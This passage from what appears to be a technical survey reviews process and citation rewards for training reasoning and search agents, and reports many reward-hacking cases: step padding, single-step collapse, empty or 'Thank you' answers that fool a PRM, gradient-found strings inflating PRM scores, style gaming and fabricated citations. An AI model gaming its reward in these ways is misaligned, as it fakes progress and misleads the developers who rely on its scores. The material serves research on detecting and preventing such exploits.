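reward = 0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The first term is a mean, and the policy inflated it by adding steps. A failed solution with two correct steps out of three scores 0.27, and adding five trivial steps raises that to 0.35. On one problem about number bases, the policy used 19 steps after 80 updates and 39 after 270, and gave the same answer both times. This design had the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared. Using the verdict alone removes the incentive to add steps.

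Step inflation also appeared under selective advantage, a design that gives every token the advantage from the final verdict, then sets it to zero where the step's own mark disagrees. This keeps training from discouraging a correct step in a failed solution. The number of steps kept growing, and the judge struggled with the longer solutions. It marked few of their steps as wrong, so the selection had almost no effect.

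The opposite exploit came from a reward that scored each step +1 or −1 and averaged the scores. Ten steps with seven correct earn (7 − 3) / 10, or 0.4, while a solution written as one long step earns 1 if the judge marks that step correct. The policy learned to put everything into a single step, and the judge usually approved the first part, which was enough for a positive reward. Rahman and colleagues report both this collapse and the growth under selective advantage for versions without a step penalty, so the penalty appears to have stopped both.

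Training with only the verdict and the format rule gave an average accuracy of 41.1 percent on three test sets, compared with 38 percent for a reward based on reference answers and 44.0 percent for selective advantage. Step marks may therefore improve accuracy once models can no longer exploit them, but the evidence is weak. Two of the three sets come from the AIME, an American school contest with 30 problems a year, so one more solved problem in either set raises the average by about 1.1 points.

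### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that summing step scores is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. This method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In one training example, the model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and then six steps of working, several of them wrong. The thinking steps got advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. All six working steps got negative advantages, including one with a score of 0.90. Updates like this taught the model to write preliminary thinking without solving the problem.

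Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. In practice, PURE approximates this by multiplying each score r by a weight:

weight = exp(−r / T) / (sum of exp(−r / T) over all steps)

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With the T of 0.1 that Cheng and colleagues used, the three-step example above totals 0.201, and adding the five trivial steps raises the total only to 0.203.

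With the sum, training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, its average score on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and the model reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 it reached with a reward for correct answers.

Reward hacking still occurred in every run that used PRM scores alone. At update 270 of one run, the PRM reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM rates each step without access to what follows, so it can't detect that a harmless opening is the whole answer. Using the minimum step score doesn't prevent this, because an answer without any mathematics has no bad step. It also favours short answers, since an extra step can lower the minimum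 but never raise it. The score of 49.3 comes from the best checkpoint, and a developer would need a gold measure to identify it.

Cheng and colleagues then added an answer check for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems. Training remained stable, and the average rose to 53.3. Almost all of that gain came from one contest set, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent. The average over the other four was 46.0, up from 45.4. However, PRM scores with answer checks also beat PRM scores alone on two other models, by 2 and 3 points.

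Even the combination failed when the weight of the PRM scores was doubled. The model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. Counting such solutions as wrong helped little because the model learned kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

Using the minimum also makes the reward sensitive to false alarms. Suppose a PRM mistakenly gives a low score to 2 percent of correct steps, at random. About 18 percent of flawless ten-step solutions and 45 percent of flawless thirty-step solutions would then contain at least one low score, and training would treat them all as failures. The mean is less sensitive. If one step is mistakenly scored 0.1 and nine others are scored 0.9, the mean is 0.82, while the minimum is 0.1. If the PRM consistently underrates a valid method, the minimum penalises every solution that uses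 it.

### Attacks on a fixed scorer and exploitation in training

A PRM's mistakes can do harm even when it isn't used to train a policy. Beam search, for example, extends several partial solutions at once and keeps those with the highest scores. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the solver wrote that x is at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. The PRM gave the step 0.973, and the search ended in a wrong answer. The paper's remedy changes neither model. It finds patterns in the PRM's internal activity that are typical of overrated steps, then averages the scores a step would get with and without each pattern. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes another case without training, in which scores rise but quality falls as a model repeatedly revises its work in response to a judge.

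In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on fixed PRMs with training against them. They tested Skywork PRMs with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. Skywork estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. The Qwen PRM is meant to identify the first error, so they used its lowest score.

They first edited existing solutions and measured how the scores of the two larger PRMs changed. Rephrasing, lengthening, shortening and reordering lowered the average score by at most 0.04. The PRMs were much less consistent about errors in logic:

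| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question, same solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| An unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| An unrelated question, same solution | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Next, they searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to AIME problems. The search used the PRM's gradients, which show how changes to the input affect the score. The smaller Skywork model's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. On eight flawed solutions to problems from another year, the same string raised the average from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and Qwen's fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Taking the minimum step score probably helped Qwen, because adding text doesn't remove the faulty step.

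Finally, they used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems, using the PRM's score as the reward. With the small Skywork model as the PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0. The policy output only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

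Qwen was the most robust to the token search, but the policy learned to exploit it completely during training. The policy could omit the solution altogether, while the search could only add text to a flawed one. Tests on fixed solutions can therefore miss a policy's easiest exploit.

Skywork's failure was partly due to style. Training raised the policy's score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the score to 0.472, so wording accounted for 43 percent of the gain. In the first test, rephrasing had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. The two results come from PRMs of different sizes, but they suggest that training led the policy to a style that the PRM overrates and that ordinary solutions seldom use. Few of the answers were correct, so the other 57 percent of the gain didn't come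 from sound reasoning either.

This was a severe test because a policy this small can solve almost none of these problems and had little chance of raising its reward by solving more. PURE's larger policy trained on easier problems and made real progress before it started to produce empty answers.

### Rewarding reasoning only when the answer is right

Another defence is to count the process reward only when an independent check confirms the outcome. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, use such a gate, originally called Posterior-GRPO, to train models that write code. A reward model scores the reasoning as a whole from 0 to 1, and software runs the program on a set of tests. The reward is

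reward = format + outcome + (outcome × process)

where format is 1 if the output has the required structure, and outcome is 1 if the program passes every test. A well-formatted program that fails earns 1, however good its reasoning looks. One that passes earns between 2 and 3. If the process score were simply added without the gate, a failing program with perfect-looking reasoning would earn 2, the same as a working program whose reasoning scored 0.

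Without the gate, the process score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 updates while performance on programming problems stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the process score by the share of tests passed, worked better than simple addition but worse than the strict gate. With the strict gate, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5 percent on coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9 percent when trained on outcomes alone and 50.4 percent before training.

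The reward model behind these gains preferred the sound reasoning in only 62.6 percent of 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, where guessing would get 50 percent. The gate can apparently use a scorer that would be far too weak to serve as a reward by itself.

The gate also gives GRPO something to learn from when every attempt in a group succeeds, since the process scores still differ. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If seven of eight working programs have a process score of 0.50 and the eighth has 0.52, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.47, the same as if it were the only program that worked. The reward model's errors therefore still influence which style of reasoning the policy adopts.

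Gating requires a reliable outcome check and gives no partial credit for failed attempts. That is a serious loss on problems the policy almost never solves, where step scores could be most useful. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the reverse arrangement for a problem whose answer is 117. A correct answer earns 1.0, a known near miss of 118 earns 0.6, and any other attempt earns its process score. This restores partial credit, but also the incentive to pad. According to the paper, policies often repeat early steps known to earn credit, so its scheme subtracts 0.3 when an attempt goes in circles without reaching the answer. The PRM itself has to detect the repetition, so a policy could still gain reward from loops the PRM misses.

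## Judging queries and search rounds

Search steps are hard to score, even though each round of search has a clear beginning and end. Unlike a mathematical solution, which contains only what the model wrote, a search trajectory also contains pages chosen by a search engine, so the success of a step depends partly on something the agent doesn't control.

### What a judge can score in one round

A search round consists of some reasoning, a query and the results. A judge can rate four things about the round, shown here with the Tarnholm question.

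| What the judge rates | Good example | Bad example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a search was needed | Looking for Veld's birthplace when no page has given it | Searching again after a page has dated the railway to 1874 |
| Whether the query was apt | "Marta Veld birthplace" | "famous architects" |
| Whether the results helped | A page that names Tarnholm | A page about a different architect called Veld |
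| Whether the next inference follows | "The missing fact is Tarnholm's railway date" | "She died in Vask, so she was born there" |

A query is harder to rate than a line such as 12 × 8 = 96, which anyone can check by reading it, because a good query can return nothing. A well-chosen query looks like a failure when the search corpus lacks the needed page, as Zhao and colleagues found it often does, but a vague query such as "famous architects" might happen to bring up Veld's page. A judge will tend to rate the lucky query higher if it reads the results, but it can't tell whether the search achieved anything if it reads only the query.

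The rest of the trajectory is also not enough to judge a search. A wrong line of algebra usually makes the later steps wrong, but an agent can recover from a bad search by trying a better one. A search that looks redundant may be a sensible check on a doubtful fact. The agent may also answer correctly from memory after a series of useless searches.

### RAG-Gym and Re2Search++

*RAG-Gym* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a framework for training and comparing search agents. At each step, the agent uses the question, its past queries and the retrieved documents to decide whether to issue a query or give a final answer.

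To create step labels, the researchers had an untrained agent propose several possible next actions at each point. GPT-4o ranked them by three criteria:

- Sufficiency: if the history already contains enough information, answering should rank above searching.
- Utility: a query should be precise and relevant to the question.
- Non-redundancy: a query should seek something new.

The prompt told GPT-4o to assume that the agent knew nothing about the subject beyond what it had retrieved. Under that rule, an answer from memory should rank low even if it is right. GPT-4o ranked the actions before the search engine ran any of the proposed queries, so a lucky result could not influence the ranking. The agent then carried out the top-ranked action, and the process repeated. The researchers kept only trajectories that ended in a correct answer.

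They used the rankings to train a reward model, which they call a critic, with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of actions proposed at the same point. When the agent is in use, it samples ten actions at every step and carries out the one with the highest critic score. The same pairs can also train the agent through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred actions more likely relative to rejected ones and needs no separate reward model.

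The critic helped more than DPO. The tests used a common type of agent, which alternates between reasoning and searching, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It averaged 45.0 on four question sets before training, 51.6 after DPO and 56.5 with the critic. The scores are mostly F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference. A critic trained on the Llama model's trajectories could also guide GPT-4o-mini without retraining, which is useful when a developer can't change a model's weights.

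The framework's own agent, Re2Search, drafts an answer, looks for the first claim in its reasoning that the retrieved documents don't support, and makes that claim its next query. If the agent has drafted "Veld was born in Tarnholm, which got its railway in 1874" and has a source only for the birthplace, it searches for the railway date. Re2Search++ adds DPO and the critic. It matched or beat agents trained on outcomes alone and found more of the documents known to be relevant, with a similar number of searches or fewer. However, generating and scoring ten candidates for every action takes extra computation.

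### False positives in rollout labels

Xiong and colleagues also compared critics trained on labels from GPT-4o, from the Llama model, and from rollouts, the sampled continuations that Math-Shepherd introduced for mathematics. The comparison included random labels and an outcome-only baseline.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia, the critic trained on rollout labels gave an F1 of 49.6. This was worse than the outcome-only baseline, which used no step labels and reached 55.6. The critic trained on GPT-4o's labels reached 57.9.

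The researchers blame false positives. Suppose the policy can already give the year Tarnholm's railway arrived, 1874, without searching. It searches for "famous architects", reads an irrelevant page, and answers correctly in six of eight continuations, so the useless query gets a value of 0.75. A critic trained on many such labels learns to approve queries that contribute nothing.

False positives are a weakness of rollout labels, but they probably don't fully explain the result. The outcome-only baseline also depends on final answers, so lucky successes should mislead it too, yet it beat the rollout labels by 6 points. Noise from a limited number of continuations may have contributed. The comparison is stronger evidence that GPT-4o's labels are good than that false positives made the rollout labels bad.

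A reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels agreed with medically trained annotators 85.8 percent of the time on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model needed more training data for MedQA than for the general questions. With only 250 training examples, it made the agent perform worse than with no reward model, and results were best at 1,000 examples, the largest number tested.

MedQA accuracy also fell from 72.8 to 71.2 percent when the number of candidate actions rose from 15 to 20. Xiong and colleagues suggest reward hacking as the cause, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad action that the critic overrates. The drop is about 20 of 1,273 questions, so it could also be noise.

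### CW-GRPO

A critic like this can choose between actions without changing the policy. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge during reinforcement learning. Its method, CW-GRPO, uses the judge's scores to determine which search rounds get the credit for a correct answer, rather than adding them to the reward.

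The method has four steps:

1. GRPO computes each attempt's advantage from its final answer, with the same exact-match reward as Search-R1.
2. A judge, the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B, gives every search round two marks of 0 or 1. Retrieval utility is 1 if the results contain relevant information that earlier rounds had not found. Reasoning correctness is 1 if the reasoning follows from the documents retrieved so far and the query seeks something useful.
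3. The software multiplies the two marks to get p, which is 1 only if the round passes both tests.
4. In successful attempts, the software redistributes the advantage among the search rounds:

weight = exp(α × p) / (sum of exp(α × p) over all search rounds)

round's advantage = attempt's advantage × weight × number of search rounds

α controls how strongly the credit is concentrated. When α is 0, every round gets the same advantage, as in ordinary GRPO, and when it is infinite, the rounds that pass share all the credit. The search rounds' advantages always average to the attempt's original advantage, which the final answer also keeps.

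Suppose an attempt at the Tarnholm question has an advantage of +1.62 and contains three searches. The first finds a page that names Veld and gives her birthplace. The second looks up her birthplace again and finds nothing new, so p is 0. The third finds the railway date.

| Search round | p | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architect of the lighthouse | 1 | +1.62 | +2.05 | +2.43 |
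| Veld's birthplace, again | 0 | +1.62 | +0.76 | 0 |
| Tarnholm's railway | 1 | +1.62 | +2.05 | +2.43 |

In failed attempts, every round gets the same negative advantage. Wang and colleagues argue that it is usually unclear which round caused the failure. The corpus may lack the page, an odd-looking query may be a legitimate check, or the searches may be reasonable but the final answer overconfident. Treating all rounds the same avoids unreliable blame, but it also discourages good queries in failed attempts.

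The researchers tested the method on 400 questions that a 72-billion-parameter model had failed. CW-GRPO raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 29.88 with ordinary GRPO to 31.38, and that of Qwen3-1.7B from 21.00 to 22.31. The reported gains of 5.0 and 6.3 percent are relative. The absolute gains are 1.5 and 1.3 points, or about six and five more correct answers out of 400. On the smaller model, another method with step rewards scored 22.19, almost the same as CW-GRPO.

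With only one of the judge's marks, the larger model scored lower than the 29.88 it reached with ordinary GRPO. It scored 29.19 with only the reasoning mark and 28.56 with only the retrieval mark. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two marks are needed together, because a round can combine sound reasoning with an uninformative search, or find a useful page that the model then misreads. These differences are small for a test of 400 questions, so some of the pattern may be chance.

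The judge agreed with a human annotator on 93 of 97 search rounds. This figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions against human labels and all 97 rounds came from successful attempts. According to the human labels, rounds failed more often in attempts with more searches. In attempts with two searches, 3 of 20 rounds failed at least one test, compared with 24 of 42 in attempts with four or more.

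CW-GRPO doesn't fully solve the problem of lucky answers. If every search in a successful attempt is useless, p is 0 for all of them, so their weights are equal. Taken literally, the formula then gives each search the full advantage, as ordinary GRPO does. The novelty test also gives no credit for confirming a fact in a second source. During training, the judge withheld credit from about 14 percent of the rounds in successful attempts.

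### PRO-Step

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) focus in *PRO-Step* on lucky answers, where flawed retrieval happens to lead to a correct answer. They argue that earlier methods with step rewards still score each step by the final answer, and so reward this flawed retrieval. Their process reward model instead checks whether each step is logically valid and supported by the retrieved documents.

They sampled 16 attempts at each of 2,000 questions and had an open-weight model, QwQ-32B, label about 110,000 steps as good or bad. The instructions told it to label steps bad by default and to treat claims the documents didn't support as hallucinations. A query was good if it was specific, returned relevant documents, or tried a new strategy after a failure. Because a search agent can recover from an error, the labeller didn't mark everything after one as wrong, as annotators in the early mathematics work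 had. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM to write an explanation and a verdict for each step.

The researchers used the PRM to build training pairs through tree search. From each point in an attempt, the policy samples up to three possible next steps, and the software explores what follows from them. It ranks steps by

value = average result of the explored paths + 0.3 × PRM verdict

A path's score depends mainly on the F1 of its final answer, with a discount for length. A query with an average score of 0.70 keeps that value if the PRM rejects it. Another query with an average of 0.60 gets 0.90 if the PRM approves it, so it becomes the preferred one. DPO then trains the policy on 15,877 pairs. Final answers still matter a great deal, because the researchers kept a pair only if the preferred step led to a clearly better answer than the rejected one.

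With the PRM, a 7-billion-parameter policy gave exact-match answers to 34.5 percent of questions, averaged over five test sets, compared with 32.7 percent when the pairs came from the same trees without the PRM. The size of the gain is uncertain because the results varied erratically with the PRM's weight. A weight of 0.5 gave 31.4 percent, worse than no PRM, and a weight of 1.0 gave 33.4 percent.

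To test their main claim, Kim and colleagues measured how many correct answers came from attempts with at least one flawed intermediate step:

| Method | Correct answers out of 1,500 | Share with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| PRO-Step | 474 | 26.8% |
| Same trees, no PRM | 447 | 40.3% |
| Search-R1 | 439 | 33.3% |
| ReasonRAG | 430 | 21.6% |

The PRM clearly reduced the share of flawed successes compared with the version without it. But QwQ-32B both labelled the PRM's training data and identified the flaws here, so the test partly measures how well the policy learned QwQ-32B's criteria. A bigger problem for the claim is that ReasonRAG, which scores steps entirely by where they lead, had the lowest share of flawed successes. Its lead over PRO-Step was not statistically significant, but the result shows that scoring by outcomes doesn't always produce more flawed reasoning.

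The labels are less reliable for searches and reasoning steps than for answers. When Claude Opus 4.7 rated 500 of the steps using the same instructions, it agreed with QwQ-32B on 91 percent of answers, 77 percent of searches and 56 percent of pure reasoning steps. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82, 0.52 and 0.12 respectively. Reasoning steps without a search made up only 0.5 percent of the PRM's training data, so their near-random labels probably did little harm. Errors in the search labels probably matter more, because searches made up 71 percent of the data.

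Even so, a PRM trained on search data was much more useful than one trained for mathematics. Kim and colleagues sampled up to 128 attempts per question and used different PRMs to pick one. As the pool grew, the mathematics PRM and a general-purpose PRM chose worse answers and often did worse than a majority vote. They rewarded plausible reasoning without checking it against the documents. The search PRM beat the majority vote by 4.9 F1 points on one of three test sets and roughly matched it on the other two.

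The researchers also had an untrained model rewrite failed attempts using the PRM's criticism, then added the results to the training pairs. Training accuracy again improved, from 81 to 91 percent, while the agent got much worse, with average exact match falling from 34.5 to 23.8 percent. The rewritten steps were full of commentary on the criticism, which the policy would never receive in normal use.

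### Step values without a judge

Tree search can also score steps without any judge, by applying the rollout method from mathematics with the branches placed at search rounds.

ReasonRAG is the method behind *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, which the first section compared with Search-R1. Zhang and colleagues estimate a step's value as

value = average over continuations of (F1 of the answer × αⁿ)

where n is the number of steps in the attempt and α is a decay factor of at most 1. They ran the tree search with GPT-4o and extracted 13,289 preference pairs from 4,603 questions for DPO. Steps include writing a query, extracting evidence from the results and giving the answer.

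The decay discourages wasted searches, but it also rewards shortcuts. If α is 0.9, an agent that confirms both of Veld's buildings makes four searches in nine steps, and a correct answer scores 0.39. An agent that skips the lighthouse makes three searches in seven steps and scores 0.48 for the same answer, so ReasonRAG would train the policy to skip the check.

*TREEPS-RAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the tree during reinforcement learning, using the current policy. In the standard setting, the policy writes eight possible first steps. The software keeps two of them and has the policy write four continuations of each, and so on for up to four levels. In total, this takes about as much computation as eight separate attempts.

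The software avoids exploring the same path twice by comparing the passages that different queries retrieved. If two queries each return three passages and share two of them, their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5, because they returned four distinct passages in total. The software groups similar queries and keeps one from each group.

A step's value V is the share of finished attempts below it that reach the correct answer. Its advantage compares that value with the average for the whole question and with the value of the step before it:

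advantage = (2 × V(step) − V(question) − V(previous step)) / √(number of finished attempts below the step)

Suppose the average for the Tarnholm question is 0.4, and the step that identified Veld has a value of 0.5. If the next query is about her birthplace and three of the four attempts below it succeed, its value is 0.75 and its advantage is (2 × 0.75 − 0.4 − 0.5) / 2, or +0.30. If the query is about her awards and one of the four attempts succeeds, its advantage is −0.20.

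With the same training data and number of attempts, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.7 percent exact match over seven test sets when trained with TreePS-RAG, compared with 47.0 percent for Search-R1. The improvement on an older Qwen model was over 9 points, but that comparison used scores from the original Search-R1 paper, where the training was different. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the full method scored 49.0. Keeping the tree but giving every step in an attempt the same advantage reduced this to 46.7, so the benefit came from the step values.

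These results appear to conflict with *RAG-Gym*, where rollout labels did worse than outcomes alone. A plausible explanation is that TreePS-RAG compares steps with their alternatives instead of training a critic on the labels. If the policy can answer a question from memory, all the branches succeed equally often whatever they search for, so their values don't differ. The values also come from the current policy, so they don't become outdated as it learns. ReasonRAG computes its values in advance, and when Zhang and colleagues reproduced it with Qwen3-8B, it scored below Search-R1 on all five test sets where they compared the two.

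The values in such a small tree are still noisy. With four finished attempts below a step and a true success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is at least 0.25, which is as large as the differences in the example. Exploring a larger tree raised the smaller Qwen3 model's average only from 49.0 to 49.5.

### Cost, noise and gaming

Each of the four approaches has a comparison that changes little except the source of the step signal. The gains are small and similar, but the scores can't be compared between rows because they come from different models and tests.

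| Method | Source of the step signal | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Gym critic | GPT-4o's rankings | 55.6 F1 | 57.9 F1 |
| CW-GRPO, 8B | Judge's marks on each round | 29.9% | 31.4% |
| PRO-Step | PRM's verdicts in tree search | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| TreePS-RAG, 8B | Results of sampled continuations | 47.0% | 48.7% |

Other choices can easily outweigh gains of around 2 points. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, completing the search corpus mattered more than the training method.

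Using a judge also adds more computation than the reported increase in training time suggests. CW-GRPO took 11.7 hours to train, compared with 8.8 for ordinary GRPO, an increase that Wang and colleagues report as about 33 percent. But it used five processors instead of four, so total processor time rose by 66 percent. *AgentTune* (2026), a software framework for training agents, uses its judge mainly for evaluation, on the grounds that calling a judge for every attempt adds a lot of delay for a small improvement in the signal. For scoring during training, it offers a small text classifier instead.

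Judges seem fairly accurate when the question is narrow and the evidence is in front of them. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), a judge identifies when a search agent first found support for a claim. For 91 percent of 67 claims, it was right about whether the agent had found support, and for 94 percent, it was right about which source came first. The sample is small, so even if the claims were independent, the true rate for the first task could be from about 82 to 96 percent. Deciding whether a query was good is a vaguer task, and the weak agreement on search steps in *PRO-Step* suggests that judges are less reliable at it.

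The designs also differ in what a policy could gain by fooling the scorer. TreePS-RAG has no judge to fool, but it can still reward lucky guesses and shortcuts. In CW-GRPO, impressive-looking searches get no extra reward if the final answer is wrong, much like the gated reward in *ReCode*. Within a successful attempt, however, the judge's mistakes can have a large effect, because if it approves only one of nine search rounds, that round gets nine times the usual advantage. The policy also writes the reasoning that the judge grades, so it could learn to describe its searches in ways the judge approves.

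None of these experiments optimizes a policy very hard against a search judge. RAG-Gym's critic and PRO-Step's PRM mostly chose among actions or built a fixed set of training pairs. CW-GRPO ran for 200 updates, during which the judge's scores and the share of correct answers rose together. That is encouraging, but some of the math policies in the previous section also improved at first, then began to exploit their scorers.

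*AgentTune* includes several defences against such exploitation. It limits the score when an agent searches too much, picks the judge's prompt at random from a set so that the policy can't adapt to one wording, and has the judge rank a batch of attempts against each other. A fixed rule also caps the score at 0.2 if an answer shares no vocabulary with the retrieved text. The rule catches only the crudest cases, because an agent could pass by copying a few words from a page it otherwise ignored.

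## Rewarding answers for the sources they cite

A citation connects a sentence of an answer to a page, so a judge can check the citation without deciding whether the search was well planned. In the Tarnholm example, the judge only has to compare "the railway reached Tarnholm in 1874" with the local-history page. Developers can turn several kinds of citation check into a reward, but an agent can easily pass the ones that are easiest to run without doing any research.

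### WebGPT and GopherCite

Citations were first used in training to help human graders. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web in a text-only browser, save quotations from pages, and write an answer from them. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Human labellers compared pairs of answers, using the quotations to check claims without having to research each subject. The researchers then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons to predict which answers the labellers would prefer.

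The best version wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. People preferred the chosen answer to the human demonstrator's 56 percent of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69 percent of the time.

Picking the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning against the same reward model. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of a model that only imitated human demonstrations 68 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the reinforcement-learned model's answers. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that selection may have worked better because it uses more computation per question and lets the model visit many more websites, then judge what it found afterward. They also suggest that the reward model may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit because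 it had learned mostly from answers produced by imitation and selection.

GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, had to support its answer with an exact quotation. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, restricted the model's output so that it could only quote text that appeared in the source. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to verify it. These are the percentages of answers that passed both tests:

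| Method | Natural Questions (short answers) | ELI5 (explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised training, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8 | 66.9 |

Selection again helped more than reinforcement learning. Each test had only about 120 questions, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain.

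GopherCite could also use the reward model's scores to decide when not to answer. When it declined the 30 percent of questions with the lowest scores, more than 90 percent of its remaining short answers and more than 80 percent of its explanations passed. Training a policy to decline is riskier. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a search agent a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining. Without preliminary training on example searches, the agent learned to decline 99.9 percent of questions. When every attempt in a group declines, all receive the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. They then made the reward for declining depend on how often an earlier version of the model could answer that question. With preliminary training, this raised accuracy on attempted questions from 55.9 to 66.2 percent, but the share of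 all questions answered correctly fell from 55.2 to 52.9 percent.

Neither WebGPT nor GopherCite solved the problem of unreliable sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, WebGPT answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, GopherCite's answers were often plausible and supported by the evidence they cited, but rarely true. The WebGPT paper also warned that its training encouraged models to cherry-pick references that labellers would find convincing.

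### What a citation reward can check

Citation checks range from a lookup in a list to an experiment on the agent. This table orders them roughly from easiest to hardest, again using the Tarnholm question as the example.

| Check | What it requires | A failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | A list of the pages retrieved | A link to a page the agent invented |
| The source is relevant | A judge and the page | A page about railways in another country |
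| The source supports the claim | A judge and the right passage | A page that dates the railway to 1847 |
| Every claim that needs a source has one | A judge and the whole answer | An unsourced sentence about when the line closed |
| The answer depended on the source | Running the model again with altered evidence | An answer from memory with a matching page added afterwards |

Simple code can first check whether the citations in the text match the reference list. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write peer reviews, gives +1 if they match exactly and −1 otherwise. It also penalises an attempt with more than 3.5 citations per source, to stop agents from citing the same few sources over and over.

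A reward that counts citations without checking that they exist could encourage fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models from different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8 percent before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and 56.7 percent after. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in the post-trained models but lowered it in the base models. A preference model trained only on surface features of citations preferred the post-trained output 86 percent of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. The study didn't vary the reward during training, so it can't show that rewarding the number of citations causes fabrication. Naboulsi notes that ordinary instruction-following could explain the same results.

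Models can cite working links to relevant pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked research reports by 14 models. For the frontier models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to relevant pages, but the cited page supported only 39 to 77 percent of claims. Support also fell as the agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims dropped from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 percent.

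Some of these failures may come from the method. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the test. Even so, these models would have learned little from a reward for working links and relevant pages, because nearly all their attempts would have scored close to the maximum.

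### Citation precision and recall

The usual measures of citation support come from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). Citation recall is the share of statements whose cited passages together fully support them. A statement without a citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statement. A citation fails if its statement lacks full support, or if its passage can't support the statement alone but the other cited passages together can.

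One answer to the Tarnholm question makes five claims and cites four sources. Page A describes the lighthouse, page B describes the concert hall, and both name Veld as the architect. Page C gives her birthplace, and page D gives the railway's date.

| Claim | Cited pages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veld designed the Orlen lighthouse | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Veld designed the concert hall in Vask | A, B | Yes, by B alone | 1 of 2 |
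| Veld was born in Tarnholm in 1861 | C | No, C doesn't give the year | 0 of 1 |
| The railway reached Veld's birthplace in 1874 | C, D | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
| The line closed in the 1950s | None | No | None given |

Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60 percent. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67 percent. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.63.

A reward needs both citation recall and citation precision. An agent could raise recall by attaching every retrieved page to every sentence, or raise precision by citing only its safest claims, but either tactic would lower the other measure. It could still do well on both by writing very little. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top search result and citing it gives almost perfect citation scores, so they also measure whether an answer is correct and fluent.

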